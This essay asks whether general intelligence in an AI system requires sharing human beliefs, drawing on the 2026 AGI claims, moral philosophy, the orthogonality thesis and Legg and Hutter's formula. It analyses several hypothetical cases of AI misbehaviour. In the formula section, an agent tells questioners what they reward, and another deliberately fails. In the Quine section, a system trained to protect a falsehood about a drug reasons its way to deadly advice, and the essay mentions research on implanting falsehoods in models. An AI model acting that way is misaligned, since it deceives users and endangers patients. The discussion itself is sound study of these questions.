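# Must an AI system share human beliefs to count as generally intelligent?

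## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many domains, usually at or above the human level. Experts disagree about anything more precise than this rough definition. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates how general a system is from how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, were general but barely articulate. Some psychologists reject the notion of general intelligence altogether. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that it doesn't exist in machines or in people, because different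 problems call for different abilities, some of which conflict.

People who accept the term "general intelligence" disagree about whether a system can be generally intelligent while holding false, alien or unpopular views on politics, morality, religion or history.

Suppose an AI system can solve expert problems in every field. A panel of judges who believe that death is a just penalty for the worst murders asks the system for its view, and it disagrees and gives its reasons. Some of the judges consider this a defect of intelligence, while others consider it only a disagreement. A second panel, whose members think capital punishment is barbaric, examines the same system and finds nothing wrong with it. If general intelligence required sharing the judges' belief, the system would be generally intelligent when judged by the second panel but not when judged by the first, although its abilities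 are the same.

AI systems are getting close to the problem-solving ability described in this case. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored only 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, so "every field" is still an exaggeration. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He worked it out with Claude, the company's model. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances beyond his command of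 some of the mathematics.

Checking the result did not require agreeing with Claude about anything. Alpöge wrote it up as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small core program in Lean uses basic logical axioms to look for gaps in the argument. Lean's maintainers said within a day that they were satisfied. No such program exists for checking whether capital punishment is just, so the judges in the example fall back on their own beliefs.

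### Sharing, accuracy and understanding

The judges' complaint could mean that they want the system to share people's beliefs, to have accurate beliefs, or to understand what people believe. Understanding a view means being able to state it, explain why its holders find it convincing and predict what they will say next. It does not require endorsing the view. Historians of religion explain creeds they do not hold, and campaign strategists need to predict how voters they disagree with will behave.

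Human-like beliefs and accurate beliefs come apart, because plenty of popular beliefs are false and plenty of true ones have few takers.

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Common among people** | The Earth goes round the Sun | Summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun |
| **Uncommon among people** | Most of the dry weight of a tree comes out of the air | Film-makers staged the Moon landings |

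The Earth is nearest the Sun in early January, during the northern winter, and a tree builds its wood largely from carbon dioxide. A system that matched ordinary opinion would get both facts wrong, so an accurate system would disagree with much of the public. Understanding a belief is different from sharing it. A good science teacher knows that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, and also knows which wrong answer the class will give and why it seems so natural.

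Anyone who requires an AI system to share human beliefs must also specify whose beliefs. Large groups of informed people disagree about contested social issues, so no system can share everyone's beliefs about them. But a system could share the many ordinary beliefs that people on all sides hold, such as that murderers are people, that the dead stay dead, and that prisons have walls. Philosophers who tie having a mind to agreement with others generally mean agreement on ordinary beliefs like these. A system could hold all of them and still either support or oppose capital punishment.

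### Four kinds of contested matter

Accuracy looks like the safer demand, but what it amounts to depends on what people are arguing about.

Experts agree on some empirical questions that divide the public, such as whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. On these questions "accurate" has its ordinary meaning, and a system that denies the human cause is very probably wrong. It would be wrong because its claim is false, rather than because it contradicts climatologists. Expert agreement is strong evidence, but experts can be mistaken, as most geologists were when they dismissed continental drift for decades. Resistance to expert agreement also comes from more than one political camp. Doubt about climate science in the United States is more common on the right, while green parties and campaigners have led the opposition to genetically modified crops, although the main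 scientific academies consider the approved varieties as safe to eat as any other crops.

Experts disagree about other empirical questions, such as how many jobs, if any, a large rise in the minimum wage destroys. This question has a correct answer, or several for different places and different rises, but nobody can currently check a system's answer against the facts. One can still check whether the system's confidence suits the evidence. Statisticians call a forecaster calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims to which she gives a probability of 70% turn out to be true. Calibration is a property of many judgements taken together, so a single opinion on the minimum wage, left-wing or right-wing, cannot show that a system lacks it.

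Disputes over how to use a word are different. Two people may agree that a bank's lending rule turns down more black applicants than white ones, agree on how this comes about, and agree that nobody at the bank intended it. They may still differ on whether the rule is "racist", because one of them uses the word for outcomes and the other for motives. A system can be accurate about the rule, and accurate about how each group of speakers talks. After that there may be nothing left to be accurate about, only better and worse reasons for adopting one usage. (Some verbal disputes do have more in them. People who called whales fish were using a word in their own way, and biology still gave them a good reason to stop.)

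Finally there are disputes of value, for instance whether a murderer can deserve to die. Philosophers disagree about whether accuracy comes into these at all:

- Moral realists hold that there are moral facts, so that one side is mistaken in much the way that a person can be mistaken about trees.
- Relativists hold that a moral claim is true only relative to the standards of some person or society. A system could then be accurate by one society's standards and inaccurate by another's.
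- Expressivists hold that to call an execution unjust is to voice an attitude. Attitudes can be sincere or consistent, but it is hard to see how they could be accurate, although some expressivists try to win back the word "true" for them.
- Error theorists hold that moral claims do try to describe moral facts and always fail, because there are none. In that case no mind, human or artificial, has ever had an accurate belief about what anyone deserves.

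Real disagreements mix different kinds of questions. In the debate over capital punishment, whether executions deter murder is an open empirical question. Whether lethal injection is "cruel" depends partly on the meaning of a word that both describes and condemns (philosophers call such concepts thick). Whether anyone deserves execution is a question of value. A judge who marks the system down for its view of capital punishment should say which of these questions it got wrong, and it is clear what a wrong answer would be only for the question about deterrence.

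### Part of intelligence, effect of it, or sign of it

"Must" is also ambiguous. On the constitutive reading, certain beliefs are part of what it is to be generally intelligent, as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor. On the causal reading, intelligence tends to produce those beliefs. On the evidential reading, having them is a sign of intelligence. Influenza illustrates the difference. It usually causes a fever, and a fever is some sign of it, but a patient can have influenza without a fever because the illness is defined by infection with the virus.

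Different evidence bears on each reading. A single clear case of a generally intelligent mind that lacks the belief would refute a constitutive claim, and there are many candidates. Isaac Newton, for example, privately rejected the doctrine of the Trinity, which his church and university professed, and hardly anyone would count this against his intelligence. His case does not refute the causal claim, because a tendency allows exceptions. Supporting that claim would take a trend in which abler minds or stronger models are more likely to hold the belief. Even a steep trend would not affect the constitutive claim.

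The evidential claim comes down to a comparison of two probabilities. A belief is a sign of intelligence only if

P(belief | intelligent) > P(belief | not intelligent),

and the larger the ratio of the left side to the right, the stronger the sign. Suppose that the makers of every model, strong or weak, train it to give the same careful answer about capital punishment. The ratio is then about 1, and a judge who hears the answer has learned nothing about how intelligent the model is. Tests for people may have a related weakness. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argues in Scientific American that IQ tests and their relatives are snapshots of current cultural values and conditions. If he is right, a test can reward the testers' outlook without anyone having meant it to.

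### What it is for a language model to believe something

The argument so far has assumed that a machine can have beliefs. The dispute requires only a minimal sense of belief, in which a belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way and guides what a system says and does. It need not be conscious. A single sentence of output is poor evidence of such a belief, since a language model will write a villain's speech on request. The evidence is better if the model expresses the same view when the question is reworded or translated, draws consequences from that view, and relies on it in a task where nobody has asked for an opinion.

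Some researchers deny that language models have beliefs. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes them as stochastic pattern-completion systems with no beliefs and no model of the world. Formally, it describes them as walks on a vast graph of transitions between pieces of language. The thin definition will also fail to satisfy critics of functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by the role they play in producing behaviour. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, says that functionalism underlies a commentary in *Nature* that declared AGI had arrived, on the ground that language models meet the standard by which people credit one another with general intelligence.

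On the other side, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, points out to Musser that predicting the next word takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. The graph description does not refute him by itself. It is also true that a brain consists of cells that set off other cells, and that description doesn't settle whether the brain has beliefs. But if the sceptics are right, a language model has no beliefs and so cannot share human ones. In that case, either general intelligence does not require beliefs or language models do not have it.

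Most of the raw material for a model's views, or apparent views, comes from its training text. For each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose that in texts of some kind, the words "the death penalty is" are followed by "just" seven times in ten and "wrong" three times in ten. The model with the lowest average −log *p* assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. This kind of training rewards predicting what people write, regardless of who is right, and leaves the model able to produce text supporting either side. Where the text is mostly factual, as in tide tables and worked sums, getting the facts right may be the best way to predict it.

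Next, in post-training, the company trains the model further on sample answers and on ratings that people or other models give to its answers. This largely determines which of the many voices in the training text the model adopts, and so whether it takes a side on capital punishment, presents both sides or declines to answer. Finally, the company or a business customer places standing instructions ahead of every conversation. One line in these instructions can immediately reverse an opinion the model states, without changing its weights.

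The system in the example may say that capital punishment is unjust because of the balance of opinion in its training text, the preferences of the people who rated its answers, or a customer's instruction. None of these obviously reflects how well the system reasons, and an instruction to say something is weak evidence that the system believes it.

### Four positions, and the declarations of 2026

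Four positions dominate the dispute:

- **Capability is enough.** A system is as intelligent as its performance across tasks, whatever it believes or wants, a view that sits easily with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal.
- **Accurate beliefs are necessary.** A system with a false picture of the world will fail when it acts on it, so general intelligence takes beliefs that are largely true, popular or not.
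- **Having beliefs takes broad agreement with people.** By the principle of charity, nobody can interpret a speaker as believing anything without taking most of what the speaker believes to be true, so a mind that disagreed with us about nearly everything would not be recognisable as a mind.
- **Moral understanding is necessary.** A system that cannot grasp moral reasons is missing part of what a general intelligence has to understand.

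Little depended on the choice until 2026, when company leaders began to announce that AGI existed. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists at a briefing on Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". On 6 September, a few days after Astra was released, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared on X that the system had achieved AGI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such declaration of the year and points out that his company sells GPUs.

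AGI Society found no definition, test or threshold in either man's statements, and says that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman more or less concedes the point. He says that people have their own definitions, and that OpenAI's early expectation of a moment that everyone would recognise has not been met. He still says that "we're into the AGI era now", and expects a model around now, perhaps Astra or the one before or after it, to cross "most people's AGI threshold". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

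The Riemann proof set off another round of debate. On 22 November Elon Musk announced the arrival of superintelligence, a level beyond AGI, in a post that named no model and gave no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and that no machine can yet drive itself in all conditions. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) notes that neither AGI nor superintelligence has an agreed threshold, so the two men may have been arguing partly about what a word means. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick first defined AGI as a system that matches the majority of human experts in most of the intellectual work that people can do on a computer.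 He then judged that Anthropic's newest model was "almost" there, a verdict readers can dispute because his definition makes clear what would count against it.

If each person sets their own threshold for AGI, they can require anything, including agreement with their politics. Someone who finds Astra's answers on religion or race obtuse can deny that it is AGI for that reason, and Huang's statement gives no basis for saying they have misunderstood the term. The disagreement is about more than taste. In Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticises OpenAI's charter for measuring AGI by economically valuable work, and so ranking productivity above ethical judgement and social knowledge. Governments have begun to write AGI into strategies and policies, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns in Scientific American that how those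 policies apply could depend on which definition officials have in mind.

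## The view that capability is enough

Immanuel Kant thought justice required executing murderers. He wrote in 1797 that even a society about to dissolve itself should first execute the last murderer in its prisons. Cesare Beccaria had argued in 1764 that states should give up the death penalty almost entirely, and Kant called his argument sophistry. At least one of them may have been badly wrong, but nobody concludes that either man lacked general intelligence.

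Other contested questions also have able people on both sides. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opposed abortion, and the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended it. Gary Becker and David Card both won the Nobel prize in economics. Becker held that raising the minimum wage puts people out of work, while Card compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum and found no loss of jobs. Cases like these support an argument that no particular belief on such questions is a condition of general intelligence:

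1. On every contested social question, some people on each side are generally intelligent.
2. If a particular answer were a condition of general intelligence, nobody who rejected it would be generally intelligent.
3. So no particular answer to a contested social question is a condition of general intelligence in people.
4. General intelligence requires no belief of a machine that it does not require of a person.
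5. So no particular answer is a condition of general intelligence in a machine.

Step 1 is hard to deny, because a question only counts as contested if large groups of informed people disagree about it. A partisan could insist that everyone on the other side is unintelligent, but would then have to say so of either Kant or Beccaria. Step 2 defines "condition". Critics of AI are more likely to reject step 4, arguing that we know things about people that we don't know about machines.

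The argument proves less than it may seem to. It considers contested beliefs one at a time, and a mind that can do without any one of them may not be able to do without all of them. It also doesn't apply to someone who denies what hardly anyone disputes, such as that the dead stay dead. And it is compatible with requiring a system to understand beliefs it doesn't share. Kant could state Beccaria's argument before he attacked it, and a machine that couldn't follow the case against its own view would lack an ability that Kant had.

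### Goals and beliefs

Philosophers have a second, older argument that intelligence does not determine a mind's outlook. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that we use reason to discover facts, including which means lead to which ends, but that reason alone cannot produce a desire. On his account, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched wants something appalling but has made no mistake in reasoning, because a desire in itself is neither reasonable nor unreasonable.

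Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to machines in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), the paper that gave the orthogonality thesis its name. The goals that it pairs with almost any level of intelligence are final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. His examples include a highly intelligent system that wants only to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He does not need Hume to be right about reason in general. Even if a fully rational being would have to care about morality, he argues, a machine might be superb at planning and lack whatever part of rationality does the caring. (Some philosophers reply that a really general intelligence would question its goals as well as pursue them.)

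Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, defended the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) by working out what its opponents have to believe. If no highly intelligent system could have the final goal of making paperclips, then no efficient algorithm for pursuing that goal can exist. A human society that badly wanted to build one would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. No pattern of rewards could train a system to have the goal, and no evolutionary pressure could produce a creature that had it. The society couldn't even pursue the goal effectively itself, because a well-organised society of people devoted to making paperclips would be an intelligent system with that goal.

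These consequences are very hard to accept, so Armstrong's argument is persuasive about what is possible. It doesn't help predict which goals a company's training will produce, because the thesis would still be true if some goals were common among real systems and others vanishingly rare.

The orthogonality thesis concerns final goals and by itself implies nothing about false beliefs, a limit that people often miss when they cite it in arguments about AI and opinion. Hume thought reason could judge beliefs, and he allowed that we can call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false one, as when someone longs for a fruit that does not exist or chooses means that cannot work. False beliefs also count against a system under Bostrom's definition of intelligence, since a system that is wrong about enough of the world will be bad at prediction. Even a system whose goal is as pointless as counting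 grains of sand needs accurate beliefs about where the sand is.

The thesis therefore bears only indirectly on the judges who object to a system's view of capital punishment. If expressivists are right that "executions are unjust" expresses an attitude, then the system's view is close to being one of its goals, and the thesis suggests that intelligence does not determine it. If moral realists are right, the view is a belief about a moral fact, and a system can hold such a belief without having a matching goal. A system whose goal is to make paperclips could correctly believe that theft is wrong and still steal wire. A belief about whether executions deter murder is not a final goal on either account. For beliefs of that kind, anyone who thinks capability is enough needs the argument from disagreement or a definition of intelligence that does not mention beliefs.

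### A measure of intelligence with no list of beliefs

The best-known formal definition of this kind comes from two computer scientists. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of human intelligence from psychologists and looked for what they had in common. Most connected intelligence with succeeding at something, while leaving open what the something was. One of the psychologists, Robert Sternberg, pointed out that some people want good grades and others want to be a basketball player or an actress. Legg and Hutter's informal summary was that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

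Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The rule may describe a program, or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward in light of what has happened so far. A reward is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing.
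- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
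- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

For example, if there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent with an expected reward of 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other would score 0.8/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.106. An agent with expected rewards of 0.4 and 1.0 would score only about 0.081, despite its larger total reward, because it earns more of that reward where the weight is small. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, excels in one fairly complex environment, which has little weight, and fails in almost all the others, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that just keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

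The weights encode Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They depend somewhat on the choice of programming language, which amounts to a choice of starting assumptions about the world. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and leave a practical test to later work.

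An agent's score depends only on its actions and the resulting rewards, and nothing in the formula refers to its beliefs. Legg and Hutter point out that an incorrect picture of an environment can be as good as a correct one if the errors don't affect reward. They also distinguish intelligence from being right on a given occasion. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Saying "yes" wins each of the first twelve notes, so any sensible player says "yes" to the 13th, and the questioner shoots him. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and live. It was intelligent to believe that "yes" was safe, even though the belief was false.

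Applied to the judges' complaint, the formula gives no credit for any opinion in itself, but it does reward an agent for saying whatever the questioner wants. Imagine an environment that asks the agent 100 times whether capital punishment is just and gives a reward of 0.01 for each "yes". A second environment is identical except that it rewards each "no". The programs for the two environments are almost the same, so their weights in the formula are close. An agent that says "no" on principle gets 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. An agent that starts with "no" and switches if it gets no reward receives 0.99 and 1. The principled agent would therefore score lower, even if it understood both environments perfectly.

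This happens because the formula assumes that the agent pursues the reward. Legg and Hutter write that the agent's goal is to get as much reward as it can, and that "in a sense its goal is fixed". Environments differ in what they reward. A brilliant sand-counter would therefore score low in most of them, since few reward counting sand, unless it wanted the reward as a means to counting sand. An agent that was trying to fail could score lower than one that acts at random. Taken strictly, then, the formula conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. If high intelligence is a high Υ, an agent cannot combine it with just any final goal, because it has to behave as if it wanted the reward.

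One could instead score each agent by its own goals. Legg and Hutter mention a more accurate set-up in which a separate goal system interprets the state of the world and issues the rewards. But if any goal is allowed, a stone credited with the goal of lying still would succeed nearly everywhere. It is better to measure what the agent could achieve across many goals if it tried. Teachers do this informally when they refuse to judge a bored pupil's ability by her blank exam paper. The score then no longer depends on what the agent happens to want, and the tester still doesn't check its beliefs against a list. The practical difficulty is that the tester has to know whether the system was trying.

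### Errors and strange minds

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use a capability standard in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the *Nature* commentary that Salvaggio attacked for its functionalism. For general intelligence, they require enough breadth across subjects such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and enough depth within each. They decide what is enough by comparison with clear cases, such as people, who qualify, and pocket calculators, which don't. They consider any exact threshold between the two arbitrary.

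In an article for the university, Johnson writes that the four don't think general intelligence requires perfection, since no person is perfect. They also don't think a system has to master every subject, work the way a human mind does, or surpass people. The four sort the evidence into three tiers, which run from ordinary conversation through expert problem-solving to revolutionary discoveries, and hold that the leading models had reached the first two. They treat the third as more than we require of people, few of whom have revolutionised a science. They conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

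Chen and colleagues' treatment of error is the part of their argument most relevant to contested beliefs. Language models sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence, which engineers call hallucination. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not rule out general intelligence, because people also have false memories, biases and illusions, often assert them confidently, and are still generally intelligent. If factual errors do not disqualify a system, it is hard to see how an unpopular opinion could, since it may not be an error. They do not say how much error would be too much, and they probably can't, because their standard is based on clear cases.

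Some philosophers found the comparison too hasty. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Elisa Freschi objects that language models make mistakes of a completely different type from human mistakes. This raises the question of whether an odd mistake should count more against a system's intelligence than a familiar one. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can usually tell you roughly where her own knowledge is shaky, while a model's errors are unpredictable. This objection is more serious, because knowing where one is likely to be wrong is itself a useful ability.

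Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that an AI system need not share human beliefs to count as generally intelligent. They call an intelligence strange, rather than familiar, to the degree that it differs from ours. A strange intelligence may be far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Even within one subject, it may combine an insight with a blunder that hardly any person would make. Their main example is image recognition, where engineers can make a program mislabel a picture by altering it in ways people can't see. Critics have taken such failures as proof that the program never grasped what it was labelling, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues indicating that the programs respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see. Optical illusions fool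 people just as reliably without leading anyone to conclude that people are unintelligent.

They write about abilities and mistakes rather than political opinions, but the distinction applies to opinions too. A system whose moral views struck everyone as bizarre would be less familiar, but showing that it was less intelligent would take a further argument. They also ask who "we" are when we call a mind familiar. A hunter-gatherer's way of thinking may be strange to a professor in California, but that is no reason for the professor to rate it lower. Their advice also implies that one brilliant performance doesn't establish general intelligence, just as one silly error doesn't refute it, so the Riemann proof is not enough on its own to show that Claude is generally intelligent.

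They accept Legg and Hutter's broad idea of intelligence but disagree with them on one point. They think goals and environments are so numerous and varied that any single score depends on an arbitrary choice of weights, and that another equally plausible set would give a different ranking. If so, "as intelligent as a person" may have no precise meaning. That would be awkward for anyone announcing AGI, but it would not help the judges, who would still need to explain why agreement with them should be among the things weighed.

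Chen and colleagues also deny that an intelligent system needs goals of its own. They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) calls this a mistake, arguing that intelligence is competence directed at an end and that a system serving only other people's ends is a tool whose intelligence belongs to its user. On this view, a general intelligence must decide for itself what is worth doing, because in an open-ended situation nobody has set the task. Even if that is right, a system could meet the requirement to have goals without having any particular ones.

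### Likeness to humans as evidence

Chen and colleagues present the demand for human likeness as a bias in favour of our own species, but Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, thinks it is ordinary good reasoning. His comment, which appears on both Daily Nous and Leiter Reports, starts from an old thought experiment about a gigantic table containing a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would pass any typed test, but Maudlin says nobody would call it in the least intelligent. He concludes that behaviour is only evidence of intelligence, and that we should judge that evidence in light of everything else we know. For example, a shopper can tell at a glance that the fruit in a grocery grew on a plant, but a glance would no longer be enough if she learned that many people had been making convincing imitations.

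Maudlin counts the fact that a speaker has a human brain as background knowledge of this kind. On his view, we first understand intelligence from our own case, and we ascribe it to others when we have reason to think they are doing something similar in a similar way. A computer did not grow up or go to school, and a large team of engineers built it to produce these outputs. He would find the inference to intelligence more plausible for a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved.

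Legg and Hutter had already responded to a version of the look-up table argument by the philosopher Ned Block. They said they do not care how an agent produces its results so long as it can solve a huge range of problems. That is a reasonable attitude for engineers, but it doesn't answer Maudlin, who is asking what the word "intelligence" applies to.

A more direct reply is that the table is possible but explains nothing about real systems. Somebody has to fill in a table, and nobody had the missing steps of the Riemann proof to put in it. Maudlin says that the table makes a conceptual point and that its practicality is irrelevant. He also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can produce good outputs without being larger than the universe. But it is disputed whether language models are unintelligent, and the table cannot settle that dispute because they do not work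 by looking up stored conversations.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) raises a related objection to Chen and colleagues, who treat people and language models as two black boxes, each judged by its outputs. Vannacci thinks only the human is a black box, because nobody fully understands how the brain produces thought. Engineers do know how a language model works: it statistically optimises its predictions of the next piece of text. This mechanism explains the model's behaviour without appeal to understanding. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

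A complete account of how brain cells produce behaviour would not show that people were unintelligent, any more than it would show that they had no beliefs, so this standard gives the wrong result for people. Vannacci can answer that people need no such test, since we took the concept of intelligence from them. But then their intelligence never depended on our ignorance of how their brains work, and knowing how a machine works should not rule out its being intelligent.

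A third criticism in the same correspondence is that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's letter, cites an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people but used different criteria. When the evidence about a politically controversial source was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a confident rating, even when the material flagged the uncertainty.

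Overconfidence is a weakness in the models tested, but a capability test can detect it by checking how well calibrated a model is. The result also counts against using shared beliefs as the criterion, because the models agreed with people and that agreement hid their overconfidence.

Maudlin, Vannacci and Quattrociocchi's group all ask that a machine reach its answers in a humanlike way, without requiring the same answers that humans reach. Kant and Beccaria had the same kind of brain and broadly the same kind of upbringing, yet they reached opposite conclusions about capital punishment. If Maudlin is right, step 4 of the argument from disagreement needs a qualification, because a machine may have to show something about its workings that we take for granted in a person, though it would still not have to show that it agreed with us about capital punishment.

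Testers have often confused intelligence with humanness. Legg and Hutter complain that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, measures humanness, so a machine has to fake slow arithmetic and typing errors to do well. They mention a contest in which a judge mistook a woman for a machine because she knew too much about Shakespeare.

Ignorance is a harder case for the capability view than disagreement. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter writes on his blog, Leiter Reports, that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Judges give only legal reasons in their opinions, but politics or economic policy also influences some of them. A model trained on the opinions takes the stated reasons for the real ones. When another participant suggested that this was ignorance rather than lack of intelligence, Leiter replied that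 it makes the models less intelligent than people who understand what courts are doing. A defender of the capability view can accept part of this without adding any belief to the definition of general intelligence, since a system that misunderstands judges will presumably predict their rulings badly and score lower on tasks that depend on those predictions. The definition doesn't settle the factual question of how many such mistakes a system could make and still perform well across many fields.

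## The view that accurate beliefs are required

Leiter complained that language models misunderstand one profession. Some writers go further and hold that a system with a false picture of the world is not generally intelligent, whatever its test scores.

Supporters of this view argue that plans based on false beliefs tend to fail. A skilled navigator whose chart puts a reef a mile from its real position can still run onto it. But everyone has some false beliefs, and a navigator who is wrong about one reef can be right about the rest of the ocean. Supporters therefore need a reason to think that errors about one subject lead to errors about others.

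### How one falsehood forces others

In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that we never test a belief on its own, because it takes many beliefs together to predict anything. When a prediction fails, we learn that at least one of them is false, but not which one. He wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere. Quine later compared a person's beliefs to a web, with observations at the edge and logic and mathematics near the middle, where a change would affect the most other beliefs.

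Those changes are the cost of protecting a falsehood. Suppose a drug company trains a system never to give up the belief that its best-selling drug is harmless to the liver. Hospitals then report that patients on the drug develop liver damage five times as often as similar patients who take something else. The system might reason as follows:

1. The drug is harmless, so something else must have damaged these patients' livers. Probably they were already ill when they started taking it.
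2. Their blood tests before treatment were normal, so the tests must miss early liver disease.
3. Hospitals use the same tests to monitor patients on hundreds of other drugs, so nobody knows whether those drugs are safe either.
4. Doctors should stop prescribing all of them until somebody invents a better test.

Every step is reasonable given the protected belief, but the advice would kill people. A cleverer system would just reach the same advice sooner. The system could avoid the conclusion by deciding that the tests fail only in patients who take this drug. But it has no evidence for that exception, and it will need another one when a surgeon examines the damaged livers directly.

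Something like this happened in the Soviet Union. In 1948 Stalin gave official backing to the doctrine of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Lysenko also taught that plants of the same species do not compete with each other. Foresters who followed him sowed acorns in dense clusters across the steppe, and most of the trees died. Yet in 1949 Soviet physicists tested an atomic bomb. By one account, officials had cancelled a conference that would have condemned relativity and quantum mechanics, because the head of the bomb project warned them that the bomb depended on both theories. The falsehoods did great damage to biology and farming but little to physics. Quine's argument explains why a falsehood can spread, but how far it spreads in a given mind is an empirical question. Researchers have begun to study it by implanting falsehoods in language models.

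### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thought that AI systems had a deeper problem than their errors. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is calculation with representations by a system that does not itself understand what they are about. He described judgment as the kind of understanding that "knows the difference between appearance and reality" (quoted in drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, 2022). A system with judgment defers to the world, and knows that when its representation doesn't match the facts, the representation has to change.

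Smith gives the example of a computer instructed to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive. A trickster swaps the stick just before the computer copies the file, so the file goes to the wrong one. A person could make the same mistake, but a person who learned of the swap would understand that the file had gone to the wrong place. Smith thought the computer had no way to distinguish the original stick from "what is in the drive". An engineer could make the computer check the stick's serial number, although Smith could reply that this only replaces one description with another. According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, he thought every existing and planned approach to AI was limited to reckoning.

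Smith drew heavily on the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Haugeland later explained why giving a damn matters for truth. If a chess player sees what looks like a rook moving diagonally, she looks again and asks whether the piece was a bishop or her opponent is cheating. If nothing explains it and it keeps happening, she has to admit that they are not playing chess. Similarly, a scientist who gets a result that her theory rules out has to find a mistake in the experiment or eventually give up the theory. Haugeland thought that someone who could be indifferent to a seemingly impossible result would not really have beliefs about the world, because nothing would count for her as getting it wrong.

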